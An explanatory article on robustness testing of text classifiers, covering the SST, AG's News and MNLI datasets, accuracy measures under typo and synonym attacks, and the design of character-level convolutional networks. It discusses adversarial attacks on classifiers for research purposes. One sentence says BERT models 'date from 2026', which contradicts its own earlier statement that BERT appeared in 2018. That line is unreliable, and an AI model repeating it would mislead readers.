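# Character-level convolutional networks and the SST, MNLI and AG's News datasets in research on text robustness

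## What a robustness test of a text classifier measures

A text classifier, such as a spam filter, assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. A classifier is robust if its answer is unaffected by changes that should not matter, such as a typing error, a synonym or a new source of text. Much of the research on robustness relies on a few public datasets, chiefly the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), AG's News and MNLI, and some of it uses small convolutional networks that read text one character at a time.

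Each of these datasets has a different task. SST is for sentiment classification, where the label is the writer's opinion, so "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude" is negative. In AG's News, the label is the topic, so "The central bank raised interest rates on Thursday" belongs under business. MNLI is for entailment, where the model gets two sentences and has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. If the first is "A woman is playing the violin on a stage", then "A woman is playing an instrument" follows from it. "The stage is empty" contradicts the first sentence, and "The woman is a professional" is neutral because it could be true or false.

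Models for these tasks split text into different units. A word-level model treats each word as an indivisible unit, so "terible" has no built-in connection to "terrible". A character-level convolutional network takes individual letters, digits and punctuation marks as input and applies the same small filters at every position. Most current language models use subword tokens, which are frequent pieces of words, so "unwatchable" might become "un", "watch" and "able". BERT-type models, named after a network that Google released in 2018, learn from large amounts of text by filling in hidden tokens, and researchers then train them further on labelled examples of one task. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, are much larger networks that learn to predict the next token. Researchers can use one as a classifier by adding an instruction before the text and treating the reply as the label.

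### Four choices behind every score

A robustness test combines a model, a dataset, a perturbation set and a measure. The perturbation set contains all the altered versions of a text that the test allows. Its size usually depends on an edit budget, the maximum number of edits allowed in one text.

In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) consider the SST sentence "you 've seen them a million times" with up to three typing errors, each replacing a letter with one neighbour on an American keyboard. The sentence has 26 letters, so it has 26 altered versions with one error, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, for a total of 2,951. A computer can test all of them. The same rule gives over 1.4 million versions for the longest texts in the SST test set, and other rules allow too many versions to check them all.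 In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let every word of a film review change to a similar word at the same time, which gave the median review 10³¹ versions.

Keyboard swaps leave the length of a text unchanged, but real typing errors often do not. Researchers measure those with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. The distance between "great film" and "grat films" is 2, because the change requires deleting the "e" and adding an "s", and no single edit is enough. Comparing the texts position by position would give 8 differences, because the missing "e" shifts the characters after it. To compute the distance, a program compares the first characters of the two texts. If they match, it drops both and continues with the rest. If they differ,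 it counts one edit and continues with whichever of the three operations leads to the smallest total. Two letters in the wrong order, as in "flim", count as two edits, although a common variant counts them as one.

The rule for which edits are allowed matters a good deal, even when the number of edits is the same. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) allowed any insertion, deletion or replacement of a single character in the texts of AG's News, which gave up to 85,686 versions of one text. The keyboard rule of Huang and colleagues gives at most 722 with one edit, yet an abstract could describe either test as a test of "one typo".

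Every perturbation set relies on the assumption that the altered texts should have the same label as the original. This is mostly safe for keyboard typos but much less safe for synonym substitutions.

### Chosen edits and text from elsewhere

Robustness tests measure two things that are easily confused. One is whether someone can deliberately cause a wrong answer with a small edit. This is a worst-case measure, so a classifier that mislabels even one of 2,951 versions of a sentence fails on that sentence. The other is whether accuracy holds on text from another source, for instance when a classifier trained on film reviews is used on reviews of kettles. Such a difference between training texts and later texts is called distribution shift. Nobody picks the later texts to fool the model, and the score is an ordinary average over them.

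In *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, a survey of natural language processing (NLP), Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) fit both questions into one scheme. The researcher trains a model on texts from a distribution D and measures the share of texts from a different distribution, D′, that it labels correctly. In a test of chosen edits, the researcher creates D′ by altering texts, whereas in a test of distribution shift, D′ occurs naturally. According to *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023), earlier studies typically treated the two kinds of test separately.

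Robustness to chosen edits does not necessarily carry over to unfamiliar text, or the reverse, even though both fit a common scheme. Wang and colleagues called the link underexplored for text, and cited work on images in which robustness to artificial changes might bring little or no robustness to natural ones. Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, looked for the link in three language models. They tried a technique meant to protect against chosen edits and another meant to help with unfamiliar text on both kinds of test. Scores on the two kinds of test were roughly unrelated in the smaller Llama 2 model, moved in opposite directions in the larger one, and rose together in Mixtral. These differences could easily be noise, and the tests of unfamiliar text used only 300 product reviews and 100 medical cases.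 Newer models have also replaced all three. The study gives no reason to use a score on typing errors to predict performance on text from a new source.

### The measures, on one hundred texts

Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 test texts correctly. An attack searches the perturbation set for a version of each text that the model labels wrongly, and finds one for 30 of those 90. A slower program tries every allowed edit and finds such a version for 40 texts, the same 30 and 10 more. A mathematical proof shows for 35 texts that no allowed edit changes the model's label.

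| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Unaltered texts that the model labels correctly | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| Adversarial accuracy | Texts that the model labels correctly both before and after the attack | 60 of 100, or 60% |
| Exact robust accuracy | Texts that the model labels correctly in every allowed version, found by trying them all | 50 of 100, or 50% |
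| Verified accuracy | Texts for which a proof rules out any wrongly labelled version | 35 of 100, or 35% |
| Attack success rate | Of the texts that the model first labelled correctly, those that the attack broke | 30 of 90, or 33% |

The four accuracies always come out in this order if the model, the test texts and the perturbation set stay the same. If the proof covers a text, the model labels every allowed version of it correctly, so the text also counts towards exact robust accuracy. If a text passes the full check, the attack cannot find a version that the model mislabels, so the text also counts towards adversarial accuracy. Verified accuracy therefore cannot exceed exact robust accuracy, which cannot exceed adversarial accuracy. This argument does not apply to a comparison between a proof for one typing error and an attack that can make three.

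In the example, adversarial accuracy is 10 points too high because the attack missed 10 texts that it could have broken. Verified accuracy is 15 points too low because the proof method was too coarse to prove that 15 safe texts are safe. With the same model, a better search would lower the first figure and a more precise proof would raise the second.

When the perturbation set is too large to try in full, accuracy under attack and accuracy by proof still give upper and lower bounds on the true robust accuracy. Jia and colleagues reported both for convolutional networks that classify film reviews. One network, trained so that proofs about it would succeed, scored 75.0% under attack and 74.2% by proof, which leaves less than a point of uncertainty. Another, trained on randomly altered copies of the reviews, scored 35.2% and 0.3%, so its robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between the two.

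Without a proof or a full check, an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Huang and colleagues could measure this overestimate because their keyboard rule kept the perturbation sets small enough to check every case. They trained a character-level network for SST partly on the output of an attack called HotFlip, then tested it with HotFlip at a budget of three typing errors. Clean accuracy was 79.0% and adversarial accuracy 74.9%, but exact robust accuracy was only 25.8%. A second network, trained to make its robustness easier to prove, scored 73.1% on both adversarial and exact robust accuracy. The attack scores alone would therefore favor the first network, although its exact robust accuracy was 47 points lower. HotFlip missed, for example, a single typing error in the sentence about a million times, where changing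 "seen" to "sern" switched the first network's answer from negative to positive.

Attacks have improved since. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran a newer one, Charmer, on character-level networks for AG's News, allowing one edit. For one type of network, averaged over three training runs, clean accuracy was 65.23%, adversarial accuracy 47.90%, exact robust accuracy 47.87% and verified accuracy, by their own method of proof, 32.33%. The full check showed that the attack missed almost nothing here, but with two edits that check took too long to run. The exact robust accuracy for two edits is therefore known only to lie between the verified accuracy of 11.60% and the adversarial accuracy of 32.97%.

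A higher attack success rate can come from a better search or from looser rules about which edits are allowed, so it doesn't by itself show that an attack searches better. *TextAttack* (2020), a software framework for building attacks, keeps the search and the rules in separate components so that researchers can change one and hold the other fixed. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) compared two word-level attacks, TextFooler and the older genetic attack, under the same rules. TextFooler's reported success rates had been higher, but the comparison showed that the improvement came from its more lenient rules.

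Papers also use different names for the same measure, and the same name for different measures. Huang and colleagues call clean accuracy "nominal accuracy" and exact robust accuracy "oracle accuracy", and Jia and colleagues write "certified" for "verified". *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) proposes a training method against word substitutions. Its "accuracy under attack" is calculated only over texts that the model labelled correctly before the attack, so in the example above it would be 60 of 90, or 67%, rather than 60%. On a dataset of questions from Yahoo! Answers, its convolutional network has a clean accuracy of 63.3% and an accuracy under attack of 88.6%. Multiplying the two gives a rough adversarial accuracy of 56%. The introduction also claims 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on the same dataset, but in the results table that number is the network's score against one particular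 attack. Such a score is an upper bound on what the network can withstand, but the word "certified" implies a lower bound.

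## How SST, AG's News and MNLI were made and why researchers adopted them

SST, AG's News and MNLI were all made for purposes other than testing robustness. SST came out of research on how word meanings combine into the meaning of a sentence. AG's News was meant to show that a network can classify text from characters alone, and MNLI was meant to be a harder general test of language understanding. Researchers interested in typing errors and synonyms later adopted the datasets, along with decisions about length, labels and splits that had nothing to do with edited texts.

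### SST: film reviews rated phrase by phrase

SST added new labels to sentences that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee had published in 2005. Their dataset contained 10,662 short excerpts from reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes, half labeled positive and half negative. They labeled each excerpt according to the verdict of the whole review, so a lukewarm excerpt could still count as positive.

Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, gave the same excerpts new labels. They cleaned the text and ran it through a parser, a program that arranges the parts of a sentence in a tree according to its grammar. The parser split about 1,100 excerpts into more than one sentence, which brought the total to 11,855 sentences. Every branch of a tree is a phrase. The tree for "The soup was cold", for example, contains "the soup",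 "was cold", each single word and the whole sentence. Together, the trees contained 215,154 different phrases.

Three people rated each phrase through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They used a slider with 25 positions, from very negative to very positive, that started at neutral. The phrases came up in random order so that the rest of a sentence would not influence a phrase's rating. Most raters stopped at one of five positions, so Socher and colleagues merged the ratings into five classes, from negative through neutral to positive.

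Pang and Lee's labels record what the reviewer thought of the film, but SST's new labels came from readers who judged a few words without the rest of the review. Those readers found many whole sentences neutral, although every excerpt in the 2005 collection was labeled either positive or negative.

The two-class version of SST leaves out the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the total, which makes the task much easier. The best model in the paper labelled 85.4% of the test sentences correctly with two classes and 45.7% with five. Robustness studies mostly use the two-class version, so they skip the sentences in which readers saw no clear opinion. Socher and colleagues do not report how often the three raters agreed, so it is hard to say how many of the remaining labels are doubtful.

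### AG's News: titles and summaries from a news collection

Zhang, Zhao and LeCun built AG's News and seven other datasets for *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015). Convolutional networks usually work best with large datasets, especially when their input is raw characters, and most public datasets for text classification were small. The new datasets had between 120,000 and 3.6 million training texts each, and AG's News was the smallest.

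They started from a collection of 496,835 news articles from more than 2,000 sources, already sorted into categories. They kept the four largest categories (world, sports, business, and science and technology) and used only each article's title and short description. Each category supplied 30,000 training texts and 1,900 test texts, making 120,000 training texts and 7,600 test texts in total. The dataset has no separate validation set for comparing settings before the final test. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which describes the attack of that name, set aside a tenth of the training texts for this purpose.

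The labels are the categories of the original collection. Zhang and colleagues don't describe having readers check these categories or removing duplicates, although some duplicates are likely because the 2,000 sources often print the same agency reports. The categories also overlap. For example, a reader could reasonably file the dataset's text titled "Congress Passes Bill Allowing Space Tours" under world, business or science.

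Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowd workers to sort 600 AG's News texts, half of them altered by the attack. On the unaltered half, the workers' median accuracy was 87.49%, so the typical worker disagreed with the label on about one text in eight. These texts were probably easier than average, because the researchers' own classifier had labelled all of them correctly. Some of the disagreement may be carelessness. But a classifier trained on 120,000 examples can learn where this collection puts, say, news about technology companies, while a newcomer has to guess. The researchers' classifier was wrong on only 8.27% of the full test set. A score in the nineties on AG's News therefore partly measures how well a model has learned the labelling conventions of one news collection.

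### MNLI: sentence pairs written to order

MNLI is the successor to SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, whose sentences all describe photographs. Such descriptions are short and concrete, and rarely deal with time, belief or possibility. By 2017 the best models on SNLI were within a few points of human accuracy. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, with sentences collected from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction.

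A crowd worker read each of these sentences, called a premise, and wrote three new sentences, called hypotheses: one definitely correct given the premise (labelled entailment), one possibly correct (neutral) and one definitely incorrect (contradiction). Because every premise gets one hypothesis of each type, the three labels are about equally common. The writing and validation tasks involved 387 workers.

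For the validation and test pairs, four more workers chose a label without seeing the first worker's choice. The official label is the one that at least three of the five people chose. All five agreed on 58.2% of the pairs, and on 1.8% no label got three votes. One pair in the validation set has the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The official label is neutral, but one annotator chose entailment, presumably because lacto-vegetarians do eat dairy. On pairs like this, a small change of wording could change human readers' answers as well as a model's.

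The label on each of the 392,702 training pairs comes only from the person who wrote the hypothesis, and nobody else checked it. In the pairs that other people checked, the majority overruled the writer 5.6% of the time, and 1.8% had no majority. If the training pairs are similar, a majority vote would not confirm the labels on about 29,000 of them. Williams and colleagues found nearly the same rates in SNLI, so MNLI's wider range of genres did not make the labels noticeably less reliable.

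Only five of the ten genres appear in the training set: fiction, government documents, telephone conversations, travel guides and articles from the magazine *Slate*. The other five are face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, the report on the attacks of 11 September 2001, non-fiction books from Oxford University Press, and short articles about linguistics. The validation and test sets each have a "matched" half, from the genres in the training set, and a "mismatched" half, from the others. This makes MNLI the only one of the three datasets with a built-in test of distribution shift. Williams and colleagues also put each premise in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so a model cannot benefit from memorising premises.

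### GLUE and the 872 validation sentences

SST and MNLI became much more widely used through GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018). GLUE combined nine English tasks into one benchmark, all built on datasets that researchers already regarded as "challenging and interesting". Anyone could train a model on the tasks, run it on the test texts and upload the answers to a website, which returned a score for each task and an average. The website accepted only two uploads a day per user, to stop people from tuning their models to the test set. GLUE does not include AG's News.

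The GLUE version of SST is called SST-2. Hugging Face's *GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation benchmark)*, the page from which many researchers download the data, lists 67,349 training items for SST-2, while the two-class version of the original SST has only 6,920 training sentences. SST-2 is larger because GLUE includes many phrases from the SST trees as separate training items, such as "hide new secretions from the parental units", which is labelled negative. The validation and test sets are the same sizes as in the original and contain only whole sentences.

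| Version | Classes | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, five classes | 5 | 8,544 | 1,101 | 2,210 |
| SST, two classes, sentences only | 2 | 6,920 | 872 | 1,821 |
| SST-2, as in GLUE | 2 | 67,349 | 872 | 1,821 |
| AG's News | 4 | 120,000 | none | 7,600 |
| MNLI, matched genres | 3 | 392,702 | 9,815 | 9,796 |
| MNLI, mismatched genres | 3 | none | 9,832 | 9,847 |

The MNLI figures in the table are slightly below the 10,000 pairs that Williams and colleagues collected for each set. The four sets together are 710 pairs short, or 1.8%, which matches the share of pairs without a majority label.

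Many robustness studies of SST-2 use only the 872 validation sentences for attacks, not the 1,821 test sentences. This is usually explained by saying that the test labels are secret. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023), which proposes a defence that rewrites suspicious texts, uses the validation set because the test set "is not available publicly". *Target Model Agnostic Adversarial Attacks with Query Budgets on Language Understanding Models* (2021) gives much the same reason. *EmbBERT* (2025), a study of language models for devices with less than 2 MB of memory, also gives it, for GLUE as a whole. An attack needs labels to establish whether the model was right before the text was edited, and the GLUE website returns only an overall score.

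For SST-2, though, only GLUE's own copy of the test labels is secret. Wang, Singh and colleagues state that four of their datasets have test labels that were never public. From their descriptions, these are MNLI, CoLA, QQP and a small set of pronoun puzzles. SST is not among them, because Socher and colleagues released their splits with the data in 2013. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked the SST test sentences, as did Huang and colleagues with their keyboard typos, and anyone else could have downloaded the original dataset and done the same. GLUE's hidden labels explain why researchers tend to use the 872 validation sentences, but did not force them to. For MNLI, researchers outside GLUE do have to use the validation pairs.

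The smaller set makes the results less precise. If a model withstands an attack on half of the 872 validation sentences, the margin of error is about 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points on the 1,821 test sentences. Two defences that differ by two points on the validation set could easily rank in the opposite order on another sample. Researchers also often use validation sentences to decide when to stop training, which may make a model's score on them a little too high.

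### How much one edit can change

The three datasets differ in how much a label depends on a single word. In SST, which consists of sentences from film reviews, the label can depend almost entirely on one word. For example, Socher and colleagues tested the sentence "Roger Dodger is one of the most compelling variations on this theme". Replacing "most" with "least" changes it from positive to negative.

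Simple models can do well on SST by looking for words with strong sentiment. Naive Bayes, which counts words and ignores their order, labelled 81.8% of the two-class test sentences correctly. A version that also counts pairs of neighbouring words reached 83.1%. When Socher and colleagues negated 21 positive sentences, this second version recognised the change to negative in only 19% of cases. A classifier of this kind relies on a few words per sentence, so a typing error in one of them can remove most of the evidence it uses.

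News texts are more redundant. The text about space tours also mentions outer space, tourism, legislation, the Senate and spaceflight, and a typo in one of these leaves the others intact. A typo hardly ever changes the topic for a reader, though it may still change a model's answer. Counting words works even better on AG's News than on SST. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a plain word count labelled 88.8% of the AG's News test texts correctly, with four classes to choose from.

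*CERT-ED* (2024), a method for proving robustness to edits, gives a more extreme example. It classifies many copies of a text, each with randomly chosen pieces deleted, and takes a vote. With 95% of the pieces deleted, it still labelled 87.75% of the AG's News texts correctly, although each copy of an average text then keeps only about two of its 38 words. Each copy keeps different words, so the vote draws on more of the text than any one copy contains. Still, a method given only scattered words can identify the topic nearly as well as one given the full text.

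Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, tried the same attacks on AG's News and on Pang and Lee's original film-review excerpts (MR). Their own attack replaces words using an evolutionary algorithm that combines and mutates the most successful changes. It lowered the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 84.24% to 19.51% on the film reviews, but only from 95.14% to 73.17% on the news. The gap was similar for two older types of network and for two attacks by other researchers.

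The attack replaced four or five words in both kinds of text, which is about 21% of a film review averaging 20 words and 12% of a news text averaging 43. Redundancy is a likely reason for the difference in adversarial accuracy, but the experiment cannot isolate it from other possible causes. The search stopped after a fixed number of rounds, which leaves more of a long text unexplored, and a model may be more confident about news topics than about opinions. Whatever the reason, an adversarial accuracy of 70% on AG's News is not comparable to one of 70% on film reviews.

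An MNLI label describes how the second sentence relates to the first, which is called the premise. In the earlier example of the woman playing the violin, changing "an instrument" to "a flute" in the second sentence turns entailment into contradiction, even though the new sentence is ordinary and the two words have related meanings. Editing the premise can have the same effect. Counting words is also less useful on MNLI than on SST. A baseline model from Wang, Singh and colleagues that averages the representations of the words in a text scored 79.5% on SST-2 and 57.1% on MNLI, compared with about 50% and 33% for guessing.

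This sensitivity makes MNLI easy to attack and the attacks hard to interpret. *RL-ATTACK* (2026), an attack that learns from experience which words to replace, reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to below 1% on both the matched and the mismatched pairs. It needed about 15 queries per pair and changed about 3% of the words. Some of those changes may have altered the relation between the two sentences, in which case the model should have changed its answer.

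### Why researchers settled on these datasets

All three datasets are free to download. Williams and colleagues released most of MNLI under terms that also allow others to modify and redistribute it. This is useful for research on attacks, because an attack typically produces a modified copy of a dataset, and other researchers need that copy to check the result.

The tasks also have few classes of roughly equal size, so plain accuracy is a sensible score and any wrong answer counts as a success for the attack. Having few classes also helps with proofs of robustness. The method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues compares the score of the correct class with that of every other class, and the proof holds only up to the smallest number of edits that any of these comparisons can guarantee. SST-2 requires one comparison, MNLI two and AG's News three, while the ten-class Yahoo! Answers dataset requires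 nine.

Length probably matters more. Suppose a text has *m* characters and the alphabet has *k*. Replacing one character gives *m*(*k* − 1) different texts, inserting one gives roughly *mk*, and deleting one gives at most *m*. The total is about 2*mk*, or 28,000 versions for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70. With one edit, the number of versions grows in proportion to the text's length, and with two edits, it grows with the square of the length. *RTD-Guard* (2026), a method for detecting altered texts, lists a median length of 44 words for AG's News and 161 for IMDB, a dataset of full-length film reviews. If the words are about equally long in both, one edit can produce nearly four times as many versions of a typical IMDB review as of a typical news text, and two edits about thirteen times as many.

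Attacks also take longer on long texts, even though they do not try every version. The three attacks that Singh and colleagues compared needed about twice as many queries on the news texts as on the film-review excerpts, which are about half as long. For each attack, *RTD-Guard* has one altered text for each of the 7,600 AG's News test texts, but only 10,000 for the 25,000 IMDB reviews and 5,000 for the 38,000 Yelp restaurant reviews.

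Even the AG's News test set can take too long to attack in full when a comparison is large. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* tests seven models against five attacks, which would mean 266,000 attacks on the full set, so it uses 1,000 randomly chosen texts and the same number of matched pairs from MNLI. A sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of up to three points, so many published comparisons on these datasets are less precise than the size of the test set would suggest.

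AG's News is also attractive because it has published baselines. Zhang and colleagues reported the error rates of 22 models on it, so researchers who attack a classifier can show that it was reasonably good before the attack. They can also use these baselines to measure how much accuracy a robust model loses, which robustness scores alone don't show. For example, Abad Rocamora and colleagues reported a clean accuracy of about 65% for one of their networks, more than 23 points below that of the plain word-count model from 2015.

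GLUE then made SST-2 and MNLI default choices. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a collection of altered GLUE texts, covers five of GLUE's nine tasks, including both of these. It leaves out CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, because there was no well-defined automatic attack for it, and the pronoun puzzles because there were too few of them. Whether a dataset was included thus depended partly on how easily researchers could attack it. *An LLM can Fool Itself* (2023) uses the same five tasks, but has a language model write the altered texts meant to mislead it. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, used three of the five, including SST-2, to study whether compressing Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 models makes them less robust. These models are thousands of times larger than those first tested on SST's film-review sentences in 2013.

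Finally, toolkits supply trained models along with the attacks. Singh and colleagues took all three of their target models from TextAttack, for both film reviews and news. *RTD-Guard* also took its BERT classifiers for AG's News, IMDB and Yelp from TextAttack, so that they would fit the toolkit's attacks. Using ready-made models saves work and makes results easier to compare. It also keeps older models in use, such as BERT, which both studies tested even though they date from 2026.

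### Which studies used which dataset

The table below lists twelve studies of attacks, defences and proofs. They show which datasets tend to appear together, but they are too few to measure each dataset's popularity.

| Study | Year | SST | AG's News | MNLI | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | 2017 | yes | yes | no | none |
| Huang and colleagues | 2019 | yes | yes | no | none |
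| *Adversarial GLUE* | 2021 | yes | no | yes | three more from GLUE |
| *Target Model Agnostic Adversarial Attacks with Query Budgets on Language Understanding Models* | 2021 | yes | no | yes | three more from GLUE |
| *An LLM can Fool Itself* | 2023 | yes | no | yes | three more from GLUE |
| *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* | 2023 | yes | yes | yes | one more |
| *CERT-ED* | 2024 | no | yes | no | IMDB and three more |
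| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | 2025 | yes | yes | no | IMDB, Fake-News |
| Asante and colleagues | 2025 | yes | no | yes | one more from GLUE |
| *RTD-Guard* | 2026 | no | yes | no | IMDB, Yelp |
| Singh and colleagues | 2026 | no | yes | no | MR |
| *RL-ATTACK* | 2026 | no | no | yes | SNLI |

*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* uses all three datasets and is the only study that combines AG's News with MNLI. Researchers who start from GLUE get SST-2 and MNLI together, and usually also use the question pairs of QQP. Those who work on single texts tend to choose AG's News and add a sentiment dataset. A method that does well on one of these groups of datasets has often not been tested on the other.

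Studies that need longer texts use IMDB or Yelp instead of SST. Jia and colleagues, for example, took their film reviews from IMDB. Zhang and colleagues made the Yelp data, as they did AG's News, and its two-class version has 560,000 training reviews, which they labelled using the reviewers' star ratings. Longer texts can also help a defence. When *CERT-ED* deleted 99% of the pieces, its accuracy on AG's News fell to 25%, no better than guessing, but on IMDB it was still 68%, because a couple of words remain from an average review of 231 words.

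SNLI has a similar role for MNLI. It has 550,152 training pairs, and its premises average 14 words, compared with 22 in MNLI. Its drawback is its narrow subject matter, since a model that handles edited photo captions may not handle edited government reports. *RL-ATTACK* uses both datasets. Its attack reduced the classifier's accuracy more than any other attack tested on MNLI, but several others reduced it further on SNLI, although they used about 1,000 queries per pair and changed the meaning more.

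Three of the twelve studies, by Ebrahimi, Huang, and Abad Rocamora and their respective colleagues, tested character-level convolutional networks. All three tested them on AG's News, and none used MNLI. The networks of Zhang and colleagues and of Abad Rocamora and colleagues take a single sequence of characters and return a score for each class, which suits a review or a news item but not a pair of sentences. A character-level network could handle pairs as two of the MNLI baselines do, by summarising the premise and the hypothesis separately and then comparing the summaries. The proof by Abad Rocamora and colleagues does not cover such a comparison, and a proof that did would have to allow for edits in either sentence.

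## How a character-level convolutional network classifies text

The character-level networks in robustness studies are based on one that Zhang and colleagues published together with the AG's News dataset in 2015. Convolutional networks already worked well on raw signals such as images and speech, so Zhang and colleagues treated text as a raw signal too, without a list of words or a grammar. The network has six convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, and it comes in a large and a small version.

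An AG's News item that Ebrahimi and colleagues used as an example shows how the large version works. The item begins "South Africa's historic Soweto township marks its 100th birthday" and ends "in a mood of optimism". It is 98 characters long, including spaces and the full stop, and its category is World.

### From characters to numbers

The network's alphabet has 70 characters: 26 letters, 10 digits, 33 punctuation marks and other symbols, and the new-line character. Each character becomes a one-hot vector, a list of 70 numbers with a 1 in that character's place and a 0 everywhere else. For "a" the 1 is in the first place, for "b" in the second, and so on. Spaces and any other characters outside the alphabet become 70 zeros. The standard version ignores capitalization, so "South" and "south" give the same input.

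Every input has 1,014 positions. The network ignores any text beyond that. If a text is shorter, zeros fill the remaining positions, 916 of them for the Soweto item. The AG's News texts that Abad Rocamora and colleagues used average roughly 240 characters, less than a quarter of the available length.

The text also enters the network backwards, so "mood" becomes "doom". The end of the text is therefore always at the start of the input, which helps the later layers that have separate weights for each position. Reversing the text doesn't harm the earlier layers, because all the training texts are reversed too.

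### Convolution, ReLU and max-pooling

A convolutional layer consists of filters. A filter of width *k* is a table of weights with one weight for each character of the alphabet at each of *k* neighbouring places. It slides along the text one position at a time and produces one number per window of *k* characters. If *g*(*y*) is the vector at position *y* and *f*(*x*) is the list of weights for place *x* in the window, the output at position *y* is

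*h*(*y*) = *f*(1) · *g*(*y*) + *f*(2) · *g*(*y* + 1) + … + *f*(*k*) · *g*(*y* + *k* − 1)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. (Zhang and colleagues number the weights in the opposite direction, which changes nothing because the network learns them anyway.) With one-hot vectors the multiplication is trivial. Each dot product just picks out the weight for the character that is there, and a space adds zero.

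For example, suppose a filter of width 3 passes over the word "township" (ignoring the reversal). In the first position, its weights are 1 for "o" and −1 for "s". In the second, its weight is 1 for "w". In the third, its weights are 2 for "n", −1 for "w" and 1 for "p". All its other weights are 0.

| Window | tow | own | wns | nsh | shi | hip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After convolution | −1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
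| After ReLU | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The filter responds most strongly to "own". The second row shows the effect of the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero:

ReLU(*v*) = max(0, *v*)

Without a step like this, a stack of convolutional layers could compute nothing that a single wider layer could not. Max-pooling then divides the sequence into groups of three and keeps the largest number in each:

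*p*(*y*) = max(*h*(3*y* − 2), *h*(3*y* − 1), *h*(3*y*))

The six numbers become two, 4 and 1. They still show that something like "own" occurred in the first half of the word, but not exactly where.

If a typist hits "m" instead of "n", the word becomes "towmship" and the second window gives 2 instead of 4. Two of the other five windows also contain the changed letter, but they still give 0. The result after pooling is 2 and 1.

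In the real network, the first layer has 1,024 filters of width 7, about the length of a word. Their weights start out random, and training adjusts them, along with the network's other weights, to reduce the number of wrong labels. The second layer applies its own filters to the output of the first, so each of them has 1,024 weights per position instead of 70.

### From 1,014 positions to four scores

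A filter of width *k* fits at *l* − *k* + 1 positions in a sequence of length *l*, so each convolution shortens the sequence slightly. Max-pooling divides the length by three.

| Step | Width | Positions left | Numbers per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | | 1,014 | 70 |
| Convolution 1 | 7 | 1,008 | 1,024 |
| Max-pooling | 3 | 336 | 1,024 |
| Convolution 2 | 7 | 330 | 1,024 |
| Max-pooling | 3 | 110 | 1,024 |
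| Convolution 3 | 3 | 108 | 1,024 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 106 | 1,024 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 | 104 | 1,024 |
| Convolution 6 | 3 | 102 | 1,024 |
| Max-pooling | 3 | 34 | 1,024 |

It follows from the table that each of the 34 final positions depends on a stretch of 123 characters, with each stretch starting 27 characters after the one before. The Soweto item is so short that only the first four stretches contain any of it. The other 30 positions have the same values for every text of 98 characters or fewer.

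The large network then passes all 34 × 1,024 = 34,816 numbers to its first fully connected layer, where each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The first two fully connected layers have 2,048 outputs each, and the last produces one score for each class, so four for AG's News. The network chooses the class with the highest score as the label. Classifiers of this kind usually turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 would become 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%.

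The large network has about 96 million weights for AG's News, about three quarters of them in the first fully connected layer. Zhang and colleagues used dropout to keep the network from memorising the training texts. At each training step, dropout sets a random half of the numbers passed between the fully connected layers to zero.

### Accuracy in 2015 and since

On AG's News, the large network mislabelled 12.82% of the test texts. A much simpler method had an error of 7.64%. It takes the 500,000 most frequent n-grams, here single words and sequences of up to five consecutive words, and gives each a TF-IDF weight (term frequency–inverse document frequency). The weight is the number of times the n-gram occurs in the text, multiplied by the logarithm of the total number of training texts divided by the number that contain it. In a training set of 120,000 texts, a word found in half of them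 gets a factor of log 2, or 0.69, and a word found in only 120 gets log 1,000, or 6.9. A linear classifier then combines the weights into a score for each class.

Part of the network's disadvantage came from ignoring capitals. A version that distinguished upper-case from lower-case letters had an error rate of 9.85%. Making this distinction also helped on the other English datasets with fewer than a million training texts, but mostly hurt on the larger ones. The choice also affects what counts as an edit, because replacing "p" with "P" has no effect on a network that converts everything to lower case.

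The result was different for Amazon polarity, a dataset of product reviews labelled positive or negative, with 3.6 million training texts. The best character-level network had an error of 4.93%, compared with 7.98% for n-grams. Its training data included copies of the reviews with some words replaced by synonyms from a thesaurus, and without these copies its error was 5.51%.

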